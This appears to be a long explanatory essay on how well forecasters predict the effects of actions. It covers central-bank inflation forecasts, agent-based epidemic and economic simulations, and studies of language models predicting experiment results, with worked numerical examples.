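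Another energy shock soon tested the new approach. In February 2026 the Bank forecast that inflation would be 2.0% in April, but after war broke out in the Middle East it was 2.8%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026 gave three scenarios instead of a central forecast. The Bank had left out a central forecast only once before in recent memory, at the start of the pandemic. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year in the mildest scenario. The July report included a central forecast again, and by the November report the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027.

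Scenarios help a committee think about risks, but nobody can check their calibration unless they come with probabilities. The Bank's fan charts gave probabilities by surrounding the central forecast with shaded bands, the widest of which was meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Bernanke recommended dropping the charts because they had weak foundations and the public ignored them. Taylor defends them as a reminder of how uncertain any forecast is. Bernanke suggested publishing a record of past errors instead, which would show how large the Bank's errors had been but not whether it had judged its uncertainty accurately at the time.

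### Recessions that nobody forecast

Forecasters have an even worse reputation for predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts of economic growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The average private-sector forecast had predicted only five of 153 recessions by April of the preceding year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). Forecasters usually realised that a recession year would be different from other years, but they greatly underestimated the slump until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were nearly identical to private ones, and both also missed strong booms.

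The count of five makes the forecasts look worse than they were. If the data covered every country in every year, only about one year in ten was a recession year. A well-calibrated forecaster who raised the probability of recession from 10% to 30% before one began would still have considered growth more likely, and the forecast would have been counted as a miss. The underestimates late in the year are harder to excuse, because the recession had already begun.

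The thermostat problem may also affect the count. If a central bank foresees a recession and prevents it by cutting rates, that recession never enters the data. The sample therefore contains mostly recessions that policymakers missed or could not stop, and nobody knows how many others central banks have prevented.

Averages can also hide forecasters who were right. Econbrowser's *Who's Forecasting a (Technical\*) Recession?* looks back at a survey of 52 economists from December 2007, the month a US recession began. Three predicted at least two quarters of shrinking output, and four others predicted at least one. But with 52 forecasters, a few will be right by luck, and Bernanke notes that individuals have rarely beaten the average forecast consistently.

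### Language models as economic forecasters

Economists usually test a forecasting method by backtesting, which means comparing its forecasts for past dates with what happened. This is risky with language models because the outcome may be in their training data. If someone asks a model trained in 2025 to forecast UK inflation for late 2022 as if it were August 2021, it may simply reproduce the actual figure of 10.8%. Its forecast would then be 8 percentage points closer than the Bank of England's, even if the model were no better at forecasting inflation for 2027.

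Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested for this problem by checking how much models' economic forecasts change with details of the prompt, including false dates. None of the modern models they tested passed. Good results on dates covered by a model's training data are therefore weak evidence that it can forecast.

The available remedies are all partial, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains for forecasts about individual companies. Researchers can remove names from the text, but a model may still recognise the situation from details such as a pandemic followed by a sixfold rise in gas prices. They can train a model only on text from before the forecast date, but this is expensive. Testing a model only on events after its training data ends removes the bias but leaves few cases. A model whose data ends a year ago can be tested on only about four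 quarterly inflation figures, and when a newer model replaces it, researchers have to wait for new figures again.

Other researchers try to measure how much a model remembers. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares an older model with a newer one over a period that only the newer one's training data covers. If memory explained the newer model's success, its advantage should grow in that period. The paper also benchmarks the model's forecasts against an investment portfolio built only from what the model remembers about past currency returns. Researchers are still working on how to measure such contamination, which is the subject of *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026).

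Even an uncontaminated test would usually measure how well a model predicts inflation, not how well it predicts the effect of a rate rise on inflation. A model trained only on economic data would face the thermostat problem and might conclude that higher rates cause inflation. Language models are unlikely to make that mistake because they are also trained on textbooks. But when economists' estimates of the size of an effect differ several-fold, training on all of them doesn't show a model which is right. AI systems in forecasting tournaments also predict what the Federal Reserve will decide, but those forecasts don't test whether they can predict the decision's effects.

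### Steering without forecasting far

The Bank has forecast inflation better than its errors in 2022 suggest. Over the past decade, a simple extrapolation from past inflation would have had errors more than three times as large as the Bank's for the current quarter and about 20% larger one year ahead. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the recent errors.

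At two and three years, however, the Bank did no better than the extrapolation, and this is roughly when a change in interest rates has had time to work. That is a serious weakness, but the Bank can still use its model to estimate how much raising rates by a point would change inflation. It couldn't do this with an extrapolation, even one that predicted inflation equally well. The estimate may be about right even when the inflation forecast is far off, because an unforeseen rise in gas prices, for example, adds to inflation whichever rate the Bank chooses.

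The Bank can also correct itself, since its committee meets eight times a year. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting, and a central bank might control inflation similarly by raising rates for as long as inflation was too high. The difficulty is that rate changes take time to affect inflation. Suppose someone in a shower wants water at 38°C, but it is 30°C and responds to the tap only after two minutes. If they turn the tap up by 8 degrees, notice no change after a minute and turn it up by another 8, the water will reach 46°C. If they keep correcting the whole gap every minute, it will swing between 30°C and 46°C forever. If they correct only a quarter of the gap each time, it will settle at 38°C without overshooting, and without their needing a forecast.

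Adjusting in small steps is slow. In the shower this means a few minutes of cool water, but for the Bank it could mean years of high inflation, during which people may stop expecting 2% inflation. The method also depends on being able to undo a mistake. The Bank can cut a rate that it raised too far, but this won't reopen a firm that went bankrupt in the meantime.

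## Simulating a population: an epidemic, an economy and a platform's rule change

The Bank of England's central model consists largely of equations for typical households and firms. An agent-based model instead simulates many individuals one by one and adds up what they do. The "agents" are these simulated individuals, not AI agents. Such models are attractive for forecasting the effects of one's own actions because a modeller can simulate an action hundreds of times, then run the same model without it.

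### How an agent-based model works

Suppose a town of 10,000 people wants to know whether a ban on gatherings would stop a new disease. A very simple model could answer as follows:

1. The modeller creates 10,000 simulated people and infects one of them.
2. Under the model's rules, each infected person meets 12 others, picked at random, before recovering. Each of those 12 catches the disease with a probability of 20%, unless they have already had it. At first, then, each case leads to 2.4 others on average.
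3. The computer draws random numbers to settle who meets whom and who falls ill, and continues until nobody is infected.
4. It repeats the simulation 1,000 times with new random numbers.
5. The modeller changes the rules to represent the ban, say by cutting the 12 meetings to six, and runs the model another 1,000 times.

In 1,000 runs with the ban and 1,000 without, the ban lowers the probability of a large outbreak from about 91% to about 37%. In the other runs, the disease dies out early. A large outbreak infects about 88% of the town without the ban and about 31% with it.

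With the ban, about 12% of the town catches the disease on average, but hardly any run ends near 12%. A hospital that prepared for the average would have far too many beds or far too few.

Because the modeller imposes the ban, the runs give the model's P(Y | do(a)) directly, without the thermostat problem. This probability is right for the town only if the model's rules are right, including the rule for how people respond to a ban, since some might meet at home instead.

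Modellers can allow for some of this doubt by varying the inputs as well as the random numbers. In *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia*, each run starts with slightly different assumptions about the virus, and each person's chance of passing it on depends on how many contacts they have. The range of results then reflects both randomness and uncertainty about the inputs.

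### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected the course of Covid-19 in Great Britain and the United States. They had adapted their model, now known as CovidSim, from one for planning against pandemic influenza. CovidSim distributes simulated people across a map according to real population density and lets them infect one another in places such as homes, schools and workplaces.

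Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, says in its *Research summary* that if nobody did anything to control the virus, 81% of the population would eventually catch it, and about 510,000 people in the UK and 2.2 million in the US would die.

In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson and colleagues compared this with two strategies. The first, mitigation, would slow the epidemic without necessarily stopping it. People with symptoms would isolate at home, their households would quarantine, and the elderly and others at high risk would keep their distance. This might halve deaths and cut peak demand for healthcare by two thirds, but peak demand for critical-care beds would still be eight times the available surge capacity.

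Suppression would reverse the epidemic's growth and keep cases low. It would require social distancing by the whole population, and possibly closing schools and universities, until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. In some versions, the strictest measures start when weekly intensive-care admissions pass one threshold and stop when they fall below another. With all the measures in use, projected deaths in Great Britain over two years ranged from 8,700 to 51,000, depending on the thresholds.

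The report quickly led both governments to change course, according to Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020). The projection of 510,000 deaths therefore helped prevent the situation it described. The projection was for a case in which nobody acted, so the lower death toll that followed doesn't show that it was wrong.

Voluntary changes in behaviour make the projection even harder to judge. *The coronavirus response* describes the format of Report 9's main chart as "without-and-with interventions", and the curve without interventions assumed that people would carry on as usual while hospitals filled up. But many would have stayed at home whatever the government did. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) added such a behavioural response to a simpler epidemic model, and even a relatively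 small one delayed the peak by up to 50%. Leaving voluntary caution out of the baseline therefore probably makes the policy look more effective than it was.

The suppression projections are easier to check because the UK did adopt similar measures. Actual deaths were clearly higher than the model projected in the scenario with 8,700 deaths, even after allowing for uncertain inputs. A scenario with looser thresholds came closer but still matched the data poorly. One reason is that the simulated epidemic started too slowly. However, the government never followed the report's thresholds, so this isn't a clean test either. Ferguson and colleagues also hadn't claimed that their figures would match deaths in the coming months. They mainly argued that countries would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous.

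### Which inputs drove the results

CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Many of them, such as the numerous vaccination settings, don't matter for Covid-19. Exploratory runs with 60 parameters narrowed the list to the 19 that most influence projected deaths. Three of these explain about half of the variation in deaths in the strict scenario and about two thirds in the looser one. They are the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms start to isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts.

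Only the first of those is a property of the virus. The other two concern how well a policy works once people have to follow it. A government needs to know this to forecast the effect of its own action, but in March 2020 it had little data on it.

The model also magnifies uncertainty. To measure this, one can divide the SD of each quantity by its mean, which gives its relative spread, and compare the results with the inputs:

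amplification = average relative spread of projected deaths / average relative spread of the inputs

This ratio is 0.61/0.195, or about 3.1, for the strict scenario and 0.39/0.195, or about 2.0, for the looser one. In the strict scenario, an uncertainty of about 20% in the inputs therefore becomes an uncertainty of about 60% in the deaths. The average projection over 3,000 runs was almost double the report's 8,700, and a few outcomes were five or six times as high. A single run with the best guess for every input can be a poor estimate of the model's average, so an AI agent that simulated an action only once in this way could badly underestimate the harm.

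The ranking of policies was less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the predicted numbers were. Report 9 found that the relative effectiveness of the measures hardly changed when each early case led to between 2.0 and 2.6 others, or when the share of infected people who die varied from 0.25% to 1%. A government choosing between mitigation and suppression may need little more than the ranking. But all these comparisons used the same rules for who meets whom, and a mistake in those rules could affect the ranking too.

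Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple epidemic model with a more complex one. Reasonable changes to the complex model's extra parameters altered its predictions more than switching to the simple model did, and it was hard to tell which version was closest to reality. The paper concludes that policymakers gain little from the extra complexity. That seems too general, since a model without schools can't be used to estimate the effect of closing them, but the concern is fair when nobody has measured the extra parameters.

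### An economy with a simulated person for every real one

Economists have made the same complaint about agent-based models for decades. If a modeller doesn't assume that people are perfectly rational, the simulated people could follow almost any rule, and a model with enough adjustable rules can reproduce almost any data. Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality".

In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by taking as much as possible from official statistics. Their model of Austria has one simulated person or organisation for every real one, with about 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses in 62 industries. The statistics determine, for example, how many people work in each industry, what they earn and how much steel a carmaker needs.

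The behavioural rules are simple. Each quarter, firms and households forecast growth and inflation by extrapolating from the past. Firms use these forecasts to set prices and output, and then hire workers. Customers pick firms at random, but are more likely to pick firms that are large or have low prices. If a firm goes bankrupt, its workers lose their wages and spend less, its bank may lend less, and other firms may fail as a result. The model's forecast is the average of 500 runs.

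Poledna and colleagues started their agent-based model in 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and compared its forecasts with what happened up to three years later. For GDP three years ahead, a simple extrapolation had a typical error of 2.9%. The agent-based model's error was 2.7% larger than the extrapolation's, and the error of a standard model of the kind central banks use was 3.7% smaller. The agent-based model's errors were 49% smaller than those of another statistical model, which forecast eight series together. None of these differences was statistically significant. A decade contains only about three separate three-year periods, so such a test can't distinguish models unless one is much better.

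The forecasts for single industries varied more. For real estate, the agent-based model's errors three years ahead were almost four times those of a statistical model. Poledna and colleagues attributed this to how rents are estimated in official statistics.

Knowing outside conditions helped more than choosing the right model. When Poledna and colleagues gave the agent-based model the actual figures for exports, imports and government spending, its typical error for GDP three years ahead fell from about 3.0% to about 1.3%. A simple extrapolation with the same information did almost as well. In all these tests, the model also used revised statistics, some of which appear only four or five years later, which gave it an advantage over a forecaster at the time.

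Matching the standard models was still an achievement, because earlier agent-based models of whole economies had mostly reproduced general patterns, such as booms and slumps, without forecasting specific figures. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) has since added housing markets and other features, and notes that such models sometimes forecast better than standard ones.

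None of this tested whether the model predicts the effects of an action. Poledna and colleagues did use it to forecast the aftermath of Austria's lockdown. Their forecast that recovery could take several years was close to what the country's main forecasting institutions expected. But nobody could observe Austria without the lockdown, so the agreement is little help in judging how much of the slump the lockdown caused.

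### Forecasting a platform's rule changes

Online platforms are a better place to test such forecasts because they change their rules often and can observe the results of their decisions within days. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Weibo, a Chinese social network whose users can write notes correcting other people's posts. Weibo's staff review the notes and decide which to display.

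Fan and colleagues picked five changes to the scheme between November 2023 and October 2025. For example, in May 2025 Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible notes. Four language models and 12 people familiar with the scheme received the text of each change and up to 90 days of earlier data. They predicted whether each change would increase, decrease or hardly affect four measures: the number of notes submitted, the number of people writing them, the number of notes displayed, and the average engagement (likes, comments and reposts) per note. They answered separately for the first two weeks and for days 29 to 90, which made 40 questions.

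The correct answers were estimates. For each question, Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data from before the change, including any trend and the differences between weekdays, and projected it forward to estimate what would have happened without it. The correct answer was "increase" if the real average was more than 20% above this projection, and "decrease" if it was more than 20% below. With a projection of 50 notes a day, for instance, 65 would count as an increase and 55 as no real change. After the payments began, the numbers of submissions, writers and displayed notes all rose above their projections in both periods, while engagement per note later fell below its projection.

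| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| 12 people, on average | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |
| Always answering "increase" | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The best language model answered about seven more questions correctly than the average person. This is encouraging, but the 40 questions concern only five events, and the answers to questions about the same event are often related. For instance, if more people write notes, Weibo will probably receive more notes. The 12 people might have done better by pooling their answers. The language models date from 2026, after all five changes, so they may have learned during training how some of the changes turned out.

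The answer key has weaknesses too. Weibo made the second change only six weeks after the first, so the later period for the first change includes the effects of both. Projecting a trend for three months from a short record is also risky. Anything else that happened on Weibo at the time counts as a result of the policy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish what the changes caused.

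The agent-based model's results don't belong in the table because it had a different task. It groups writers by their past activity and how often Weibo has displayed their notes, and tracks how long ago each group last contributed. Each language model read the new policy and the first 10 or 30 days of data after it took effect, then proposed how people's behaviour would change, such as how many former writers would return. Fan and colleagues adjusted these proposals to fit the early data, then used the agent-based model to forecast daily activity for the next 20 or 60 days.

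The forecasts hardly followed the actual ups and downs. Their average correlation with the actual figures ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, depending on the language model and the outcome, on a scale where 1 means the two moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. The version guided by Qwen3.6 had the smallest average error for displayed notes, about two notes a day, but its correlation with the actual figures was slightly negative.

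This is partly because the model produced one smooth line of expected values, which can't show random daily swings even if it is right about everything else. But it also missed larger peaks and reversals, which Weibo would need to foresee to have enough reviewers on a busy day. GPT-6-Astra was the best at predicting directions, but the simulation it guided also correlated weakly with daily activity.

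### Societies of language models

In the models described so far, people wrote the behavioural rules or approved the form they took. A more recent idea is to have a language model play each member of the population. The AI agent from the announcement example could then show its draft to a thousand simulated employees and read what they wrote to one another about it, and no one would have to model office gossip with equations.

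The results can look lifelike. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a virtual town with 25 characters, each played by a language model, and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, asked each other out and arrived at the right time. Human judges rated how believable the characters were, but believability doesn't show how quickly an invitation would spread among 25 real people, and the study had no real town for comparison.

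Researchers have validated language models best when the models answer as separate survey respondents. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes encouraging results of this kind and several reasons for caution about groups. Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford, found that the models' answers vary less than people's. Jacy Anthis, who advocates such simulations, warns that the models generalise poorly beyond the data they have, which could make them unreliable for studying large groups.

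Too little variation may do limited harm to a survey average but completely change how a group behaves. Suppose, in an example similar to one the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978, that 100 employees hear a rumour. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must repeat the rumour before that employee will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first employee sets off the second, who sets off the third, until all 100 have repeated it. If a language model simulates the employees and gives them all thresholds between 40 and 60, the average is about the same, but nobody goes first, so the rumour never starts.

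Advocates accept many of these problems but think researchers can solve them. Anthis argued in 2025 that social science needs tools that can keep up with technology, and that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher, would already use simulated people to help choose which message to test on real ones, but he doubted that anyone could yet trust the simulations in most uses. David Broska, also at Stanford, insists that a study of human behaviour has to "ground out in human data".

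By 2026 some developers had moved on to testing policies. Fan and colleagues cite PolicySim, a simulated social network in which language models play the users, meant to improve a platform's policies before they take effect. Their own study gives some reason to doubt this approach, but only indirectly, because its language models set the parameters of a conventional simulation and didn't play the users.

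A good test would be to repeat the Music Lab experiment with language models as the listeners. The simulation would need to match the average popularity of the songs, and its eight worlds would need to differ from one another about as much as the real ones did. A simulation that produced the same hits in every world would make an agent far too confident about the effects of its own action.

### When different rules fit the same past

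All these simulations share a weakness that more computing power doesn't remove. Many different sets of rules can fit the past equally well and still predict different results for a new action.

Suppose that in a real epidemic each case at first leads to 2.4 others. Then schools close, people become more careful at the same time, and the number falls to 0.72. One modeller assumes that closing schools cut transmission by 60% and caution cut it by 25%. Another assumes the reverse:

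First model: 2.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.72

Second model: 2.4 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.72

Both models fit the record perfectly. The government now wants to reopen schools while people are still being careful. In the first model, each case will then lead to 2.4 × 0.75 = 1.8 others, so the epidemic will grow again. In the second, each case will lead to 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 others, so it will continue to shrink. Running either model a million times would make its prediction more precise but wouldn't show which model is right.

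In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a more realistic model. Several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of people infected and immune. A government can relax its measures fairly safely only if many people are already immune. Koenen and colleagues varied only four uncertain inputs, so the true range of disagreement is probably wider.

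An agent can run several models and be more cautious where they disagree, but the models include only rules that somebody has thought of. To find out which of the two school models is right, the government would need either to get data from a place where school closures and people's caution changed at different times, or to reopen schools in a few randomly chosen districts first.

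## Language models forecasting the results of experiments

Reopening schools in a few randomly chosen districts would be a small randomised experiment. Such experiments are the best available test of whether a forecaster can predict the effects of an action, because they measure the effect itself. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike on average except for the treatment, so the difference between their average outcomes is an estimate of its effect.

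To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD). In the invented announcement records, sending the announcement lowered the chance of rumours from 25% to 20%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has an SD of √(p(1 − p)), or 0.43 when p is 25%, so the announcement's effect was about −0.12 SD.

The measured effect is still only an estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, it typically differs from the true effect by about √(2/1000), or 0.045 SD, because of chance differences between the groups. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect would therefore appear slightly wrong.

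Many researchers publish a detailed plan before they collect any data. A language model can forecast the result from the plan alone, before anyone knows what the result is.

### Simulating the participants

A 2026 *Nature* study led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The experiments had measured 469 effects among 119,330 participants in nationally representative US samples. Ashokkumar's team prompted GPT-4 to answer as respondents with different profiles, giving it the same messages and questions that the real participants saw. They calculated the predicted effect of a message as the difference between the average simulated answers with and without it.

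GPT-4's predictions ranked the effects well. A reanalysis in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) found a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and actual effects across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Overall, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Its predictions also correlated strongly with the results of studies that appeared after its training data ended, so it had probably not just memorised the answers.

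The correlations were lower on another 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many treatments at once, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason they were lower is that the treatments in a megastudy often aim at the same outcome and have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. An agent choosing between twenty drafts of one announcement has much the same problem.

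GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real effects. A correlation does not reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Forecasts that were always exactly twice the real effect would have a correlation of 1 with the real effects, but each would be as far off as a forecast of zero.

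Shao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. They then rescaled the predictions for each study, using the relation between predictions and results in the other studies. This made the error 66% lower than that of predicting no effect, so most of GPT-4's error came from getting the scale wrong.

Shao and colleagues also show how easily a simulation can seem to match human results. A common test counts a prediction as a match if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between predicted and human effects lies within some margin, such as ±0.20 SD. If the human effect is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.04, a forecast of exactly zero passes, because 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.04 is about 0.12, below 0.20.

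GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always predicting zero would have passed on 72, including 42 of the same ones. The 16 comparisons on which GPT-4 passed and a prediction of zero failed are better evidence of its ability. A simulation that ignored the treatments, but had as much random noise as GPT-4's, would have passed only 1.58 of these on average. GPT-4 therefore had real information about the effects, but much less than its 58 passes suggest.

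### Forecasting effects from research plans

A model can also forecast an experiment's effect directly, without simulating the participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models the published plans of economics studies, almost all of them randomised, on subjects such as AI tutoring, property-tax appeals and HIV medication. For each question, the models gave their average expectation and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

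Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results first became public after the model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. This avoids most of the lookahead problem that makes language models' economic forecasts hard to test. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt could test the most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 of the questions, from 21 papers released since May 2026.

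GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The table gives mean squared errors for the same 21 papers, in squared SDs. The last column subtracts the error due to chance in the experiments themselves, which Vivalt could calculate for 19 of the papers.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Without sampling error |
|---|---|---|
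| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, and 62% lower after removing sampling error. Unlike GPT-4's, its forecasts needed no rescaling to achieve this.

For the announcement, a median error of 0.053 SD would mean missing a five-point drop by 2.3 percentage points, which is accurate enough to be useful. But GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 SD, or 4.2 points for the announcement, and its root mean squared error was 0.146 SD, nearly three times the median. Most forecasts were close, but a minority were far off, and an agent that relied on the median error would be unprepared for those. Vivalt found that a few outlier papers drove the squared errors,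 although leaving out any single paper changed GPT-6 Astra's result only slightly.

For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the results fell within the models' 80% ranges, close to the 80% that calibration requires. For GPT-5.1, only 65% did. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so an agent could use the width to decide when to run an experiment instead of trusting the forecast.

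The sample may make the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt drew more than 14,000 questions from the plans but could match only a minority to results clear enough to score. Studies with detailed plans may be easier to forecast, and the models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. Some plans also reported pilot results, but GPT-6 Astra still did much better than the simple benchmarks when Vivalt excluded those studies.

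### How well people forecast experiments

The main human benchmark comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast study results before they appear. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. These attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of them had results. People overestimated effects on average, as GPT-4 did, but their average forecast was quite a good guide to the actual effect.

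Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but specialists in a study's field were no more accurate than other people. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules, often did worse, and overestimated how well behavioural interventions work.

Both people and GPT-4 overestimate effects, possibly because they learn from published research, which favours striking results. If so, asking more experts would not correct the error, because they have read the same papers. Combining forecasts from different sources can still help with other errors. Bickley notes that in Ashokkumar's study, the average of human and GPT-4 forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

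Vivalt has no human forecasts of the same 1,459 results, so it is unknown whether people would have predicted them better or worse than GPT-6 Astra. The largest difference between people and language models may be in how well they judge their own uncertainty. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident people tended to be less accurate, whereas the language models' narrower ranges were associated with smaller errors. For an agent that has to decide when to act on a forecast and when to ask for help, judging its own uncertainty well could matter more than a small improvement in average error.

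### Realistic answers can hide wrong effects

Developers who simulate people usually check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones. This resemblance, called statistical realism, is convenient to check because it requires only a survey, whereas checking a predicted effect requires an experiment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether statistical realism is a good indicator of how accurately a simulation predicts effects.

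Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 participants from 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change, or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, in the form of a task that participants could work on to have up to eight trees planted. Three small language models simulated each participant from a profile that included age, country, education, politics and household possessions. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions.

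On a scale from 0 to 100, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as accurate as the regressions' predictions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' predictions of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Both kinds of error were largest for action. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers, but this hardly showed in their predictions of individual answers.

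An example shows why realism is such a weak check. Suppose a simulation's errors for individual people are normally distributed around zero with an SD of 30 points, so that the average size of an error is 23.9 points. If the simulation now overstates everybody's answers in the treated group by 9 points, its estimate of the effect is wrong by 9 points, but the average size of an error in that group rises only to 25.0 because people differ so much from one another.

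Choosing a simulation for its realism can make its predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts on the control group and found that adding real answers from similar people improved realism the most. When they used this prompt for the whole experiment, the errors in the predicted effects increased in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the Claude model's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

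Li and Ji suggest that the models infer behaviour too directly from attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11, but in one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but those on action changed in no consistent direction. This explanation is incomplete, because a prompt that made the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour predicted effects most accurately overall, even though it raised the correlation to 0.75.

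### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one person, built from that person's earlier answers or other records. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study that found twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts in preregistered studies and identified five systematic distortions.

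Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that twins also estimated public opinion badly in aggregate, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to a companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

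These results are less of a problem for forecasts of effects. If a simulation overstates support for a policy by 15 points both with and without a message, the errors cancel out and the predicted effect of the message is right. Li and Ji found that realism and accurate effects are only weakly related, so an unrealistic simulation may still predict effects well. But an agent that tailors its messages to different groups relies on the differences between them, so it would make mistakes if the simulation exaggerated those differences.

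### Does a newer model solve the problem?

Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small models even when they were released. They acknowledge that larger or newer models might do better. Forecasts can improve greatly from one generation to the next. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts.

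But the age of the models is unlikely to explain everything. In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1 was clearly the weakest model, but on the same 21 papers GPT-6 Astra's squared error was only about 6% lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. With Li and Ji's small models, changing only the prompt removed roughly three quarters of the gap between the models' errors and the regressions' errors.

Recent models can also get the size of an effect badly wrong when they simulate participants. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in an experiment that told Americans how many other Americans wanted people to fight global warming. The message raised real participants' estimates of what others think and do by 0.351 SD, but raised simulated participants' estimates by only 0.065 SD. It hardly changed real or simulated participants' intention to speak out, so the model matched the human result on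 that outcome, but a prediction of no effect would have matched it too.

This error is in the opposite direction from GPT-4's, so an agent cannot correct every simulation by halving the effects it predicts. Shao and colleagues also simulated group discussions, in which the models again understated how much an AI facilitator had helped real groups, or got the direction of its effect wrong.

The most successful forecasts of effect sizes so far come from recent models that predict the effect directly. The study that produced these forecasts differs from Li and Ji's in its models, method and subject matter, and how much each difference contributed is not yet known. A fair comparison would have GPT-6 Astra both simulate Li and Ji's participants and directly forecast the effects of the same 11 interventions.

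### Choosing the best of twenty actions

Even unbiased forecasts become misleading when an agent uses them to choose. Suppose it has 20 possible actions, whose true effects vary around zero with an SD of 0.10. Each forecast equals the true effect plus an independent error with an SD of 0.12. The forecasts then have an SD of

√(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.156

If everything is normally distributed, the highest of 20 forecasts lies on average 1.87 SDs above the mean, at 0.156 × 1.87, or about 0.29. But an action can come first because it is good or because its forecast is too flattering. The true effects account for only a fraction k of the variation in the forecasts:

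k = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.41

The chosen action therefore delivers 0.41 × 0.29, or about 0.12, on average. Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse.

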